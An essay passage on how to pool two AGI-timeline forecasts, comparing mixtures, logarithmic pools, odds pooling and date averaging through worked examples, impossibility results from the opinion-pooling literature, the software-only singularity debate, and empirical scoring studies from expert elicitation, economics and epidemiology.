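Jehle and Fitelson argue in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that the most obvious readings of the equal weight view are untenable for a Bayesian. McCutcheon (2018) criticizes their argument and one other in *On Difference-splitting and the Equal Weight View*. He accepts an older result that peers who always split the difference are liable to become inconsistent over time, but points out that Bayesian updating approximates difference-splitting in some special scenarios. Splitting the difference might therefore still be a workable approximation, though he suggests a different equal-weight response.

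Symmetrical disagreement is the easiest such case. If two peers are at 80% and 20%, multiplying their odds gives 50%, just as averaging does. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to equate equal weight with averaging because so many of the philosophers' examples are symmetrical. The worked pair is symmetrical too, so multiplication with a flat prior in log-years gives a median of 6 years, or the end of 2032, as the mixture and both kinds of odds pooling did. Because the methods agree as a result of this symmetry, their agreement is no extra reason to believe in that date.

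Bayesian updating can also reproduce the average when the peers share all their evidence but doubt their own reading of it. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data, who know that the correct reading supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. One is 75% confident that it supports 60%, so gives rain a 55% chance. The other is 75% confident that it supports 40%, so gives rain a 45% chance. They read the data independently, so they should multiply their odds about which reading is correct. Their odds cancel, and both move to 50%. If both had started at 55%, they would have moved only to 58%, because no reading of the data supports more than 60%.

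The same reasoning applies to whole timelines. Suppose the evidence, correctly read, supports either a short curve or a long one. One forecaster is 90% confident in the short curve and the other is 90% confident in the long one, so each publishes a blend with 90% weight on the curve they favor and 10% on the other. When they combine their opinions about which reading is correct, they reach 50:50, and the resulting forecast is exactly the average of the two they published.

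Averaging and Bayesian updating match only when the two forecasters are equally confident. If the first is 95% sure of the short curve and the second is 75% sure of the long one, averaging gives the short curve a weight of 60%. Bayesian updating multiplies the first forecaster's odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the short curve by the second's odds of 3 to 1 against it, which gives 86%.

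## Which kinds of consistency each pooling rule keeps

Suppose two people publish the early and late forecasts at the end of 2026, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. Each forecaster drops the first three years from their own curve and scales up the rest. We can then get a combined forecast either by pooling the two updated curves or by updating the forecast pooled in 2026 in the same way. Under most pooling rules, these two methods give different results, even though both forecasters have learned the same thing.

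### Three quiet years

The early forecaster had given a 50% chance of three years passing without AGI, and the late forecaster had given 92%. Someone who thought in 2026 that the two forecasters were equally likely to be the one to trust should now favour the late one by 92 to 50. Dropping the first three years from the 2026 mixture has this effect, leaving weights of 35% on the early forecast and 65% on the late one. Averaging the two updated curves instead sets the weights back to 50% each. The first method gives a median of August 2036, and the second gives May 2035.

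| Median, in years from the end of 2026 | Pool in 2026, then update | Update, then pool in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pooled odds, year by year | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Averaged dates, in calendar years | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether we update the forecasts before or after pooling them. Updating on the fact that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029 multiplies each forecaster's density by zero before that date and by a constant afterwards. The geometric mean of the two densities therefore also changes by a constant factor after 2029, and rescaling removes that factor.

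This also works for less decisive news. Let η(t) stand for how likely the news was if AGI arrives at time t. Both forecasters multiply their densities by η(t), and

√(η f_early × η f_late) = η √(f_early × f_late)

so it makes no difference when the pooling happens. Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian, a property that Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, traces to Madansky in 1964. Multiplying the forecasts and dividing by a shared prior has the property too, provided one also updates the prior.

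The forecasters must agree on η(t). They can't disagree about it when the evidence is only that a year has passed without AGI, since AGI either has arrived or hasn't. But they might well disagree about how much more likely METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was if AGI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2038, in which case no single update applies to the pooled forecast.

A mismatch between the two routes can cost money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives in 2030–2036 and refunds the buyer if it arrives earlier. Under the mixture, the ticket is worth $51.55 in 2026, so someone who holds that forecast would sell it for $52. If AGI hasn't arrived three years later and they average the two updated forecasts equally again, they value the ticket at $57.37 and would buy it back for $57, losing $5. If AGI had arrived in those three years, they would have refunded the $52 and only broken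 even.

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) gives a case in which the loss is certain. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent, so everyone gives a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory succeeds. The board pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 in that case. The anvil factory then fails. The average probability that the balloon factory will fail too is 1/2, so the board pays another $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if it does. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the board would have lost the same amount by betting that the balloon factory would succeed too.

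### What no rule can do

Jehle and Fitelson test several readings of equal weight against a list of constraints. The readings are exact averaging, with or without adjustments to claims on which the two people aren't peers, and two kinds of approximate averaging. They regard three constraints as basic: peers should end up with proper probabilities, the order of pooling and learning shouldn't matter, and pooling shouldn't create disagreement where there was none. The other constraints are more open to dispute.

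| Can the reading always meet the constraint? | Exact, no adjustment | Exact, with adjustment | Approximate, same final answer | Approximate, equal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order doesn't matter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No new disagreements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peers end up agreeing exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peers move equally far | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
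| Each claim pooled separately | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agreed independence and dependence survive | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Two people who are peers about every date needn't worry about the first failure in the table, but the failure on order still applies to them. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, one peer gives a claim p a 30% chance and the other gives it 80%. Their probability for a second claim, q, is 51% if they learn that p is true and then average, but 59% if they average first and then learn p. Each peer had considered p mild evidence against q, but for someone who averaged first, p is evidence for q. This happens because, as with the three quiet years, learning p shifts weight towards the peer who expected it more strongly, and that peer also thinks q is more likely.

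Approximate averaging can avoid this, but the approximation may be rough. In the same example, at least one probability must differ from the average by more than six percentage points, and in other examples by more than ten. Jehle and Fitelson checked only cases built from two basic claims.

Russell and colleagues prove more general results about rules that give exactly one answer for every set of forecasts. They assume at least three possible outcomes, such as a list of years, and require throughout that the order of pooling and learning doesn't matter.

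- If a rule pools each claim using only people's probabilities for that claim, it must make one person a dictator, whose forecast the group always adopts.
- No rule can treat all the people alike, treat all the outcomes alike and keep every probability that everyone agrees on.
- With two people, no rule can keep every agreed probability and treat the people alike, even if it treats some outcomes specially.
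- The only continuous rules that treat all outcomes alike are weighted geometric averages, rescaled to sum to one.

If the last kind of rule must also treat forecasters alike and leave two identical forecasts unchanged, its weights must be equal. For two forecasters, the resulting rule is the equal-weight logarithmic pool.

The drawback is that the logarithmic pool sometimes changes a probability that every forecaster agrees on. Both forecasters in the worked pair gave a 42% chance that AGI would arrive in 2030–2038, but the pool gives 51%. In Russell and colleagues' example, every board member gave a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory would succeed, but the pool gives 1/2. The board therefore turns down the first bet, which is how it avoids the certain loss.

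Russell and colleagues suggest that geometric averaging may be a much better reading of "splitting the difference" than simple averaging. They acknowledge debate about how serious the problem of order is for peers who are not betting together. In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Elkin and Pettigrew describe the usual pooling axioms as more of a wish list than a coherent set of requirements, and argue that no single rule suits every occasion.

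### Should the weights go back to 50:50?

A defender of the mixture can reply that the shift from 50:50 to 35:65 is a correct update. The late forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened, which is a reason to trust that forecast more. On this view, the mixture is fine and the mistake is pooling again at 50:50, which discards this evidence.

The reply works for the company board. The half that favoured balloons had given the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of failing, and the other half had given it 1/3. A board that learned from the failure would weight them 2 to 1. Its probability that the balloon factory fails would then be 4/9, making the second bet worth about $16,400. The board would refuse to pay $18,000 for it and avoid the certain loss. Russell and colleagues say that averaging people's priors and then updating does better than simple averaging. Their impossibility results don't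 rule this out, because they cover only rules that use people's current forecasts, and this method also uses their earlier ones.

That requirement causes practical problems. Someone who first meets the two forecasters in 2029 would have to look up their 2026 forecasts. The forecasters may also have changed their minds for reasons other than the quiet years, as Kokotajlo has done in both directions since 2023. If the early forecaster has replaced the model behind the original forecast, the old model's failure to predict three quiet years is weaker evidence against the new model. A ratio of 92 to 50 is also weak evidence. If the early forecaster had meanwhile done about twice as well at predicting other things, such as benchmark results or revenue, equal weights could still be right in 2029. But that conclusion would have to come from the forecasters' record, not just from their having been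 peers in 2026.

The logarithmic pool avoids the problem of order by never changing the weights, which looks like a weakness when one forecaster does much worse. In the narrow pair, after six years without AGI, the updated mixture has 92% of its weight on the late forecast and a median around the end of 2038. The logarithmic pool still gives both forecasts an exponent of one half, and its median is in mid-2035. A rule can therefore be consistent over time without giving more weight to the forecaster who has done better.

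So the problem of order is a good argument against a policy of always averaging the current forecasts, but a weak one against averaging once and then updating the result.

### Expecting to change your mind

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, raise a different problem with averaging, which arises even if nothing happens after the forecasts come in. They define an expert as someone who started with the same probabilities as you and has since learned at least as much as you have. If you heard from just one such expert, you would adopt their probability.

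Suppose you hear one expert give a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and you adopt that number. You plan to hear a second expert and average the two numbers. Your current probability should equal the probability you expect, on average, to have afterward, because if you expected it to rise or fall, you should already have changed it. So you must expect the second expert's number to be 50% on average. Likewise, if you had heard the second expert first and adopted their number, you would have to expect the first expert's number to equal it on average.

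These two conditions can't both hold if the experts ever disagree. Write P₁ and P₂ for their probabilities and E for an average over everything they might say. Then

E(P₁ − P₂)² = E(P₁²) − 2E(P₁P₂) + E(P₂²)

If the average of P₂ given P₁ is always P₁, then E(P₁P₂) equals E(P₁²). If the average of P₁ given P₂ is also always P₂, then E(P₁P₂) equals E(P₂²) too. E((P₁ − P₂)²) is therefore zero, so the experts always give the same number. The same proof works for any fixed positive weights that add up to one.

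McCutcheon applies the result to anyone who averages her credences equally with a peer's and defers to the peer's prior credences just as she defers to her own. The difficulty for an AGI forecaster is that she can predict which way averaging will move her. If most informed people give 2029 about 20% and her own evidence has taken her to 50%, she should expect a peer to be below 50% and averaging to lower her estimate.

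Dawid and colleagues do find consistent linear rules, but these also need the experts' shared starting probability. One rule adds the experts' probabilities and subtracts the starting one, so two experts who began at 20% and are now at 30% and 40% give a combined 50%. As with multiplying the odds, the subtraction avoids counting the starting probability twice. The rule is consistent only if the evidence has the right pattern. The equal-weight logarithmic pool can be inconsistent too. In the paper's worked example, where the evidence is normally distributed, it is consistent only if the two experts have the same information. Dawid and colleagues conjecture that something similar is true in general.

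A 2018 paper by Bradley appeared to contradict the result about linear averaging, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. The theorem still doesn't apply to everyone who averages. The proof requires treating both forecasters as experts, which means adopting either one's probability after hearing it alone. Someone who thinks that only one of the two AGI forecasters deserves trust, and can't tell which, wouldn't adopt the early forecaster's 50% on that basis.

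### Grouping the years

A planner may want to know only the probability that AGI will arrive before 2030. A mixture gives 29% whether the planner averages the two forecasts year by year and then adds up the probabilities for the years before 2030, or adds up each forecaster's probabilities for those years first and then averages the two totals.

The logarithmic pool's result depends on how the years are grouped. Pooling the whole curves of the worked pair gives a 24.4% chance of AGI before 2030. Pooling only two groups, "before 2030" and "2030 or later", gives 23.1%, and splitting the later group at the end of 2038 gives 24.7%. Pooling the odds year by year always uses two groups, which is why it gave the narrow pair a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 when the logarithmic pool gave 21%.

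Kevin McConway studied this property, called marginalization, in 1981. As Russell and colleagues explain, a rule has this property exactly when the pooled probability of any claim depends only on the individual probabilities for that claim. If the rule must also assign zero probability to anything that everyone rules out, it has to be a weighted average. Insisting on marginalization therefore more or less requires using the mixture, and pooling again after news can then give a different answer from updating the earlier pooled forecast.

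The statistician Dennis Lindley rejected marginalization in 1983, arguing that grouping loses information. In the worked pair, both forecasters give 2030–2038 a 42% chance, but after three years without AGI, the early forecaster's probability for that period rises to 83% and the late forecaster's only to 45%. A planner who saw only the 42% figure would think they agree.

The same news can even move the two forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose a report is one and a half times as likely if AGI arrives in 2030–2038 as if it arrives earlier, and only a quarter as likely if it arrives after 2038. The early forecaster's chance of AGI before 2030 drops from 50% to 44%, because almost all of their remaining probability was on 2030–2038. The late forecaster's rises from 8% to 10%, because much of their remaining probability was on the years after 2038. Although they agree completely about the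 report, no single factor gives the right change in both forecasters' odds of AGI before 2030. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a LessWrong post, makes the general point that the strength of evidence against "not A" depends on how one divides the probability within it. This is also why pooling the odds year by year fails the test of order.

In a comment on the post, Mennen attributes the problem to merging outcomes within which the forecasters' beliefs differ. The post recommends working at "the correct level of aggregation" but leaves open how to find it. For a timeline, the natural choice is the finest level available, which means pooling the densities before grouping any dates. This is hard when a forecaster has published only two or three dates.

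### Several peers, one at a time

Equal weight can also go wrong when a forecaster meets several peers in turn, because the result depends on the order. Suppose you give AGI by the end of 2029 a 50% chance, and two peers give it 20% and 8%. If you split the difference with the first and then with the second, you go to 35% and then 21.5%. In the opposite order, you go to 29% and then 24.5%. Averaging all three at once gives 26%.

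If you give equal weight to your current opinion and that of each peer you meet, the last peer gets half the weight, the one before gets a quarter, and so on. After ten meetings, your original opinion has less than a thousandth of the weight, even though you never considered anyone better than yourself.

The logarithmic pool has the same fault if one applies it in steps. Suppose three equally wide lognormal forecasts have medians of 3, 12 and 48 years. Pooling all three at once with equal weight gives a median of 12 years. Pooling the first two equally, then pooling the result equally with the third, gives about 17 years. Multiplying the forecasts' densities and dividing out the prior once for each forecast after the first gives the same result in any order.

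You can fix both kinds of averaging by giving the first peer you meet a weight of one half, the second a third, the third a quarter, and so on, because your own forecast already includes those of the earlier peers. This works only if each new peer's forecast doesn't include them too. If the peer at 20% had already averaged with the peer at 8%, you would need to know what their forecast was before that.

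## Whether the two forecasters hold rival models or noisy readings of one

Two surveyors measure a hill and get 300 and 320 metres. Both have probably made small errors, so 310 metres is the natural estimate. Two historians disagree about when a ship sank. One thinks a storm sank it in March, and the other thinks pirates sank it in September. Averaging the dates to get June gives a poor estimate, because neither the storm nor the pirates would explain a sinking then.

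Two AGI forecasters may disagree because they make different errors in reading the evidence, or because they hold rival accounts of how AI progresses. In the first case, a perfect reading of the evidence would support one particular forecast, and averaging their dates cancels part of the error. In the second case, at most one account is right. Averaging their dates then gives a forecast that follows from neither account, while averaging the probabilities they assign to each date keeps their disagreement as uncertainty in the combined forecast.

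Averaging doesn't cancel all of the noise, however. The usual estimate of one reading's error variance is half the squared gap between the two readings, and the error variance of their average is half of that. The medians of the worked pair are 1.39 log-years apart, so these variances are 0.96 and 0.48. Disagreement also added 0.48 to the variance of the mixture. With only two forecasters, someone who attributes the gap to noise may therefore end up with a forecast as wide as the mixture, though centred on the midpoint. With ten forecasters scattered just as widely, the average would have an error variance of only 0.10, but disagreement would still add 0.86 to the variance of the mixture.

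All this assumes that the forecasters' stated spreads leave out the risk that they misread the evidence. If the spreads already include that risk, the averaged forecast should be narrower than either original forecast.

### The same numbers with different right answers

You can't tell from the two forecasts alone whether noise or rival models produced them. A card game shows why. A dealer gives A, B and C one card each from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B look only at their own cards and privately tell you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. Either of them would have said zero if they held the king, so C must have it and is certain to win.

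If A and B had been forecasting a fair coin toss, both would still have said 50%, and 50% would have been right. A rule that uses only their two numbers must give the same answer for the coin toss and the card game, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. In the card game, every kind of average gives 50%. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the starting odds of 1 to 2 still gives only 67%. That formula assumes independent evidence, but if C loses, either A or B has the king, so they can't both say 50%.

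We also can't tell from the size of the gap between two timelines whether the forecasters hold rival models or noisy readings of one. Mowshowitz points out that past observations are noisy and that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift dates a lot. Suppose AGI is twenty doublings away on some measure of capability, and the next doubling will take 7.2 months. A forecaster who expects every doubling to take that long gets 12 years. One who expects each doubling to take 20% less time than the last gets just under 3 years. Over the first eighteen months, the first forecaster expects 2.5 doublings and the second expects 3.1, a difference that imprecise measurements could easily hide.

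If these two forecasters have read the same data differently, they could average their readings of the acceleration instead of their dates. Their average of 10% gives 5.3 years, compared with 6 or 7.5 years from averaging dates. But if one has a theory of why doublings should speed up and the other rejects it, they hold rival models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes strong disagreement among forecasters over how far the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete should curve upwards, and says this can lead to vastly different predictions.

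In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both medians have since moved, but the two forecasters had reached those dates by putting different parameter values into the same model, so the dates look more like two readings of one model than two rival models.

### The same choice in epidemiology

People who combine epidemic models face this problem too, and often have to choose a rule before any outcomes are available. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the choice should then rest on a hypothesis about why the predictions differ. A mixture treats each prediction as a possible future, while quantile averaging (date averaging applied to other quantities) treats the differences between predictions as something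 like sampling error.

Researchers simulated a year-long outbreak among 1,000 people, using four models with different average transmission rates. In one version, two of the models assumed that immunity is permanent and two that it wanes after an average of 26 weeks. With waning immunity, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with 500–1,000 cases in total, or persists and causes 1,500–2,000. The mixture of the four models' forecasts had a peak in each range. Quantile averaging put its second peak between those ranges, at 1,000–1,500 cases. The mixture scored better than quantile averaging on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

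For the highest number of cases in a single week, by contrast, quantile averaging did better 54% of the time, and 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the mean of the four models' rates. That week usually falls in the first wave, before immunity wanes, so the models' main dispute hardly matters and they differ mostly in their transmission rates. The 71% figure illustrates the noise hypothesis more than it tests it, because the researchers had set the true rate to the models' mean.

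The better rule therefore depended on the question, even though the models and the epidemic were the same. The same may be true for AI. Two people who disagree about how much automated research will speed up further AI research could have rival models of when superintelligence arrives but only slightly different readings of when an Automated Coder does, since that milestone comes before most of the feedback. Howerton and colleagues also note that predictions may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which would call for one rule within a group and another between groups. For example, one could average Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, then form a mixture of the result and Erdil's forecast.

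### The software-only singularity

Erdil's own account suggests that he and Kokotajlo hold rival models. He told Patel that they differ mainly in how much they believe in a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI software. The easiest improvements come first and later ones take more effort, which works against this loop.

Researchers express the balance as a number called r, the returns to research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held back progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

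Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI companies have fully automated their research. He expects weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data to disappear soon afterwards. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel adds that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because one can measure whether a new idea works. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a reply from Cindy Wu, who thinks most of the work of making AGI lies in finding measurable goals that AIs can't game.

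Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence in the feedback loop. Sceptics often argue that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that its supply is fixed in this scenario. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economic formula in which even unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Ten years of software progress could still happen in four months at that limit, so sceptics would need to argue for a lower one.

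According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds errors on both sides of the debate. Some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have. They also ignored the possibility that much of this progress came from a few innovations that work best with more computing power.

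The two forecasters would need to agree on how large a speed-up counts as a singularity before averaging their probabilities. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave about a 60% chance that, after AI fully automates AI research, at least three years of progress would happen in one year. It gave a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in one year, and 10% for ten years in four months. Erdil's rough description, ten years of progress in six months, falls between the last two. Two people who accepted all of Forethought's estimates could therefore answer 15% and 60% just by using different thresholds.

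### Splitting the difference on the disputed claim

Suppose two forecasters agree on a threshold and on everything else except the chance of the feedback loop, which the first puts at 55% and the second at 15%. For both, the median arrival time for AGI is 3 years from the end of 2026 if the loop happens and 12 years if it doesn't. Each distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in the natural log of years, chosen to keep the two sets of dates apart. The 80% intervals are then 2.2–4.1 years with the loop and 8.7–16.5 years without it.

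Averaging the probabilities gives the loop a 35% chance. The odds are 1.22 to 1 and 0.18 to 1, and their geometric mean is 0.46 to 1, or about 32%. The same rules applied to the whole timelines give very similar results, but averaging the dates does not:

| | By the end of 2031 | 2032–2034 | After 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 54% | 3% | 43% |
| Second forecaster | 15% | 5% | 81% |
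| Averaged probabilities | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| Pooled odds, year by year | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| Averaged dates, in calendar years | 17% | 35% | 48% |

The mixture and the pooled odds both keep two peaks, which come from each forecaster's own uncertainty about whether the loop will happen rather than from their disagreement. Averaging the dates fills the gap between the peaks. At a cumulative probability of 40%, for example, the first forecaster's date falls in the early scenario and the second's falls in the late one, so the average lands in a period that both consider unlikely.

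Suppose instead that the first forecaster is sure the loop will happen and the second is sure it won't. Each forecast has a single peak, and the peaks are far enough apart for the mixture to have two. The mixture still gives 2032–2034 only a 4% chance. The logarithmic pool has one peak, in 2032, and gives those three years 64%, although the forecasters gave them 2% and 5%. The pool uses a geometric mean, which is large only where both forecasters see a reasonable chance. In the first version of the example, the pool kept both peaks because both forecasters gave each scenario at least 15%, whereas here each forecaster rules out the other's scenario.

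If the two forecasters agree on the dates in each scenario, averaging their probabilities for the loop gives the same result as averaging their probabilities for the dates. Both methods give 35% weight to the early curve and 65% to the late one. But a single claim is easier to argue about than two curves, and the choice between averaging probabilities and pooling odds makes little difference to the loop's probability (35% against 32%). The forecasters also don't have to decide whether their dates are noisy readings or rival predictions, because they keep both scenarios and compromise only on how likely each is.

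They may also be able to settle part of the dispute before AGI arrives. A finding that is three times as likely if the loop will happen than if it won't would raise their probability of the loop from 35% to 62%, and their probability of AGI by the end of 2031 from 34% to about 60%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for tests of this question. Chan and colleagues add that better estimates of r would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

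### When the dates are in dispute too

Erdil's 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years depends on how likely AI is to fully automate AI research in time, and how likely progress is to explode if it does. A forecaster could reach 15% by giving automation a 75% chance and a subsequent explosion 20%, or by giving them 30% and 50%. Suppose a more bullish peer gives them 80% and 70%, which makes 56% overall. The overall forecasts are 15% and 56% either way, but averaging the two automation forecasts gives a 78% chance of automation within three years in the first case, where the forecasters nearly agree about it, and 55% in the second.

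People who agree about the singularity can also disagree about when AGI will arrive. According to Forethought, Erdil and his fellow sceptic Matthew Barnett have both doubted that a software explosion would go beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, they agreed that Erdil's timelines were roughly three times as long as Barnett's. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes the gap to disagreements on other questions, including how soon AI will be able to act competently on its own, how many unknown obstacles remain and whether scaling up current methods is enough. Averaging their views on the singularity would therefore leave nearly all of the gap in place.

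Disputed dates also make it unclear what equal weight requires. Suppose the forecasters who give the loop a 55% and a 15% chance are both certain of AGI by the end of 2036 if the loop happens. If it doesn't, the first gives AGI a 60% chance by then and the second 20%. Their overall probabilities are 82% and 32%, which average 57%. But averaging each judgment separately gives a 35% chance of the loop and a 40% chance of AGI without it, or 61% overall.

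The two answers differ because the second forecaster thought a world without the loop much more likely. Someone who thinks each forecaster equally likely to be the one to trust should therefore favor the second by odds of 85 to 45 if there is no loop. The second forecaster's dates then get about 65% of the weight in that scenario, which lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 without the loop from 40% to 34% and brings the total back to 57%. Averaging the judgments separately and still getting 57% would require a different set of weights for each scenario. With several disputed claims, it would also require a probability and a set of dates for every combination of answers, which is far more than most forecasters publish.

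## What scored forecasts show about pooling rules

Researchers can compare pooling rules using past forecasts of quantities that are now known, such as inflation or weekly Covid deaths. They pool the forecasts by each rule and score the results. The rules' ranking varies by field, depending mostly on how overconfident the forecasters were and how much they disagreed.

### Why a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide

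Suppose someone has forecast the dates of many milestones that have since arrived. Each milestone's level is the probability the forecaster gave to it arriving by its actual date, so a milestone that arrived on the forecaster's median date has a level of 50%. A calibrated forecaster's levels spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a tenth of them below 10% and a tenth above 90%. The levels bunch in the middle if the forecasts are too wide and pile up at both ends if they are too narrow.

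A mixture's level for each milestone is the average of the two forecasters' levels. Averages bunch in the middle, just as two dice average close to 3.5 more often than close to 1 or 6. The mixture of two calibrated forecasts is therefore too wide unless the forecasts are always identical. Hora proved in 2004 that such a mixture can't be calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that it is always too wide, for any number of forecasts and any positive weights. In the extreme case where the two forecasters' levels are unrelated, the mixture's 80% interval contains 96% of the outcomes.

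The theorem also covers yes-or-no questions, for which Ranjan and Gneiting had proved a version in 2010. The fault there is instead that the averaged probabilities stay too close to the rate at which such events usually happen.

Few real forecasters are calibrated, though. Gneiting and Ranjan think the extra width helps explain why mixtures do well in practice, since individual forecasts are often too narrow. How overconfident two forecasters must be before the extra width is right depends on how much they disagree. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their central estimates in log-years, M the midpoint between them and y the actual outcome. Then

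½(y − μ₁)² + ½(y − μ₂)² = (y − M)² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

D is the average of the last term over many questions. If both forecasters state a variance of σ² and are calibrated, the left side averages σ², so the midpoint's squared error averages σ² − D. Averaging the dates in log-years gives a variance of σ², which is too large by D. The mixture has a variance of σ² + D, which is too large by 2D. If the forecasters are overconfident, their average squared error exceeds σ². Averaging the dates gives the right variance if the excess is D, and the mixture does if it is 2D.

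For forecasters who usually disagree by a factor of four, as the worked pair do, D is 0.48. One can then translate the required overconfidence into how often the outcome falls inside each forecaster's own 80% interval:

| Rule that gives the right width | Original pair's 80% intervals contain | Narrow pair's 80% intervals contain |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the dates, in log-years | 71% of outcomes | 55% of outcomes |
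| Averaging the probabilities | 64% of outcomes | 44% of outcomes |

The original pair need only be moderately overconfident for the mixture to be right. The two narrow forecasts can't both be calibrated if they usually disagree this much, because σ² − D would be negative.

### Experts tested on known answers

Cooke compared the rules on 49 studies done after 2006, in which 530 experts estimated quantities in their own fields, such as ice sheets, obesity and tobacco. The experts also estimated 580 quantities whose true values the researchers could look up. They gave a median and a 90% interval for each, and Cooke tested whether the true values fell in the ranges these defined as often as they should. Only 26% of the experts passed this test at the usual 5% significance level.

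| Rule | Studies in which it failed at the 5% level | Failed at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 28 of 49 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Mixture, weighted by performance | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |

Averaging the quantiles (the dates, in a timeline forecast) gave narrower forecasts than the equal-weight mixture, but in more than half of the studies these averages were too narrow to be credible. One would expect this if three quarters of the experts were badly calibrated.

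But the test favours wide forecasts. Each study had only about a dozen questions with known answers. Even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval contains ten out of ten outcomes 35% of the time, so a forecast that is somewhat too wide will rarely fail. Cooke also computed an overall score by multiplying accuracy by informativeness. The two equal-weight rules almost tied, with an average score of 0.15 for the mixture and 0.14 for the averaged quantiles. The performance-weighted mixture scored 0.55, but Cooke had set its weights using the same questions, and AGI forecasters have no such questions to set weights with.

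The mixture's advantage came from its median as well as its width. Its median typically missed the true value by 43%, compared with 63% for the average of the experts' medians (both figures are geometric means). The ordinary mean error of the averaged medians was hundreds of times larger than the mixture's, because a few answers were enormously wrong. Averaging in log-years would reduce the influence of such answers.

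Cooke also looked for ways to predict when averaging the quantiles would fail. The numbers of experts and questions were only weakly related to the results. In two of the studies, one of them about oil, the experts' intervals did not all overlap, and the experts were about equally informative. Averaged quantiles passed the test comfortably in one study, but in the oil study the probability of doing so badly by chance was about two in ten billion. The mixture passed in both. The results for averaged quantiles differed because of where the true values fell relative to the experts' estimates, which nobody could have known from the forecasts alone.

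### Economists, epidemics and electricity prices

Lichtendahl and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging quantiles beat averaging probabilities, both when the mixture was too wide and when it was too narrow. The second result is surprising because averaging quantiles gives an even narrower forecast, but they point out that its shape can make up for this.

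The result has not held up well. Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data up to the end of 2023 and added the European Central Bank's survey. They also tested the rules on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths and hourly electricity prices. They scored each forecast by the distance between its whole cumulative curve and the true value, so a misplaced median and a wrong width both worsen the score. The table shows each rule's improvement over averaging the probabilities. The last column shows their angular combining, using the angle that had done best on past data.

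| Forecasts | Averaging quantiles | Angular combining |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| US inflation | +1.4% | +1.6% |
| Euro area growth | −1.3% | 0 |
| Euro area inflation | −1.6% | 0 |
| Euro area unemployment | −2.9% | −0.9% |
| Covid deaths, whole US | +5.5% | +4.8% |
| Covid deaths, 17 worst-hit states | −8.6% | +1.0% |
| Electricity prices, three methods | −1.4% | +0.6% |

For the economists, the differences between pooling rules are too small to matter much. This may be partly because they forecast the current calendar year, some of which is already over, from largely the same published figures. If their curves are close together, the choice of pooling rule has little effect on the result.

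The Covid data, which run from June 2020 to January 2022, favoured averaging quantiles for the country as a whole but averaging probabilities for most groups of states. When Taylor and Meng used past scores to choose the angle, it stayed close to horizontal (averaging quantiles) for Florida and close to vertical (averaging probabilities) for Texas. Averaging quantiles did worse overall but better in the extreme upper tail. If two US states need different rules for the same disease, then a rule's success with epidemic forecasts, or with expert forecasts, is a weak argument for using it on AGI timelines. The earlier studies that Taylor and Meng review also disagree. Two studies of electricity prices favoured averaging probabilities and a third favoured averaging quantiles, while a study of wave heights found little difference.

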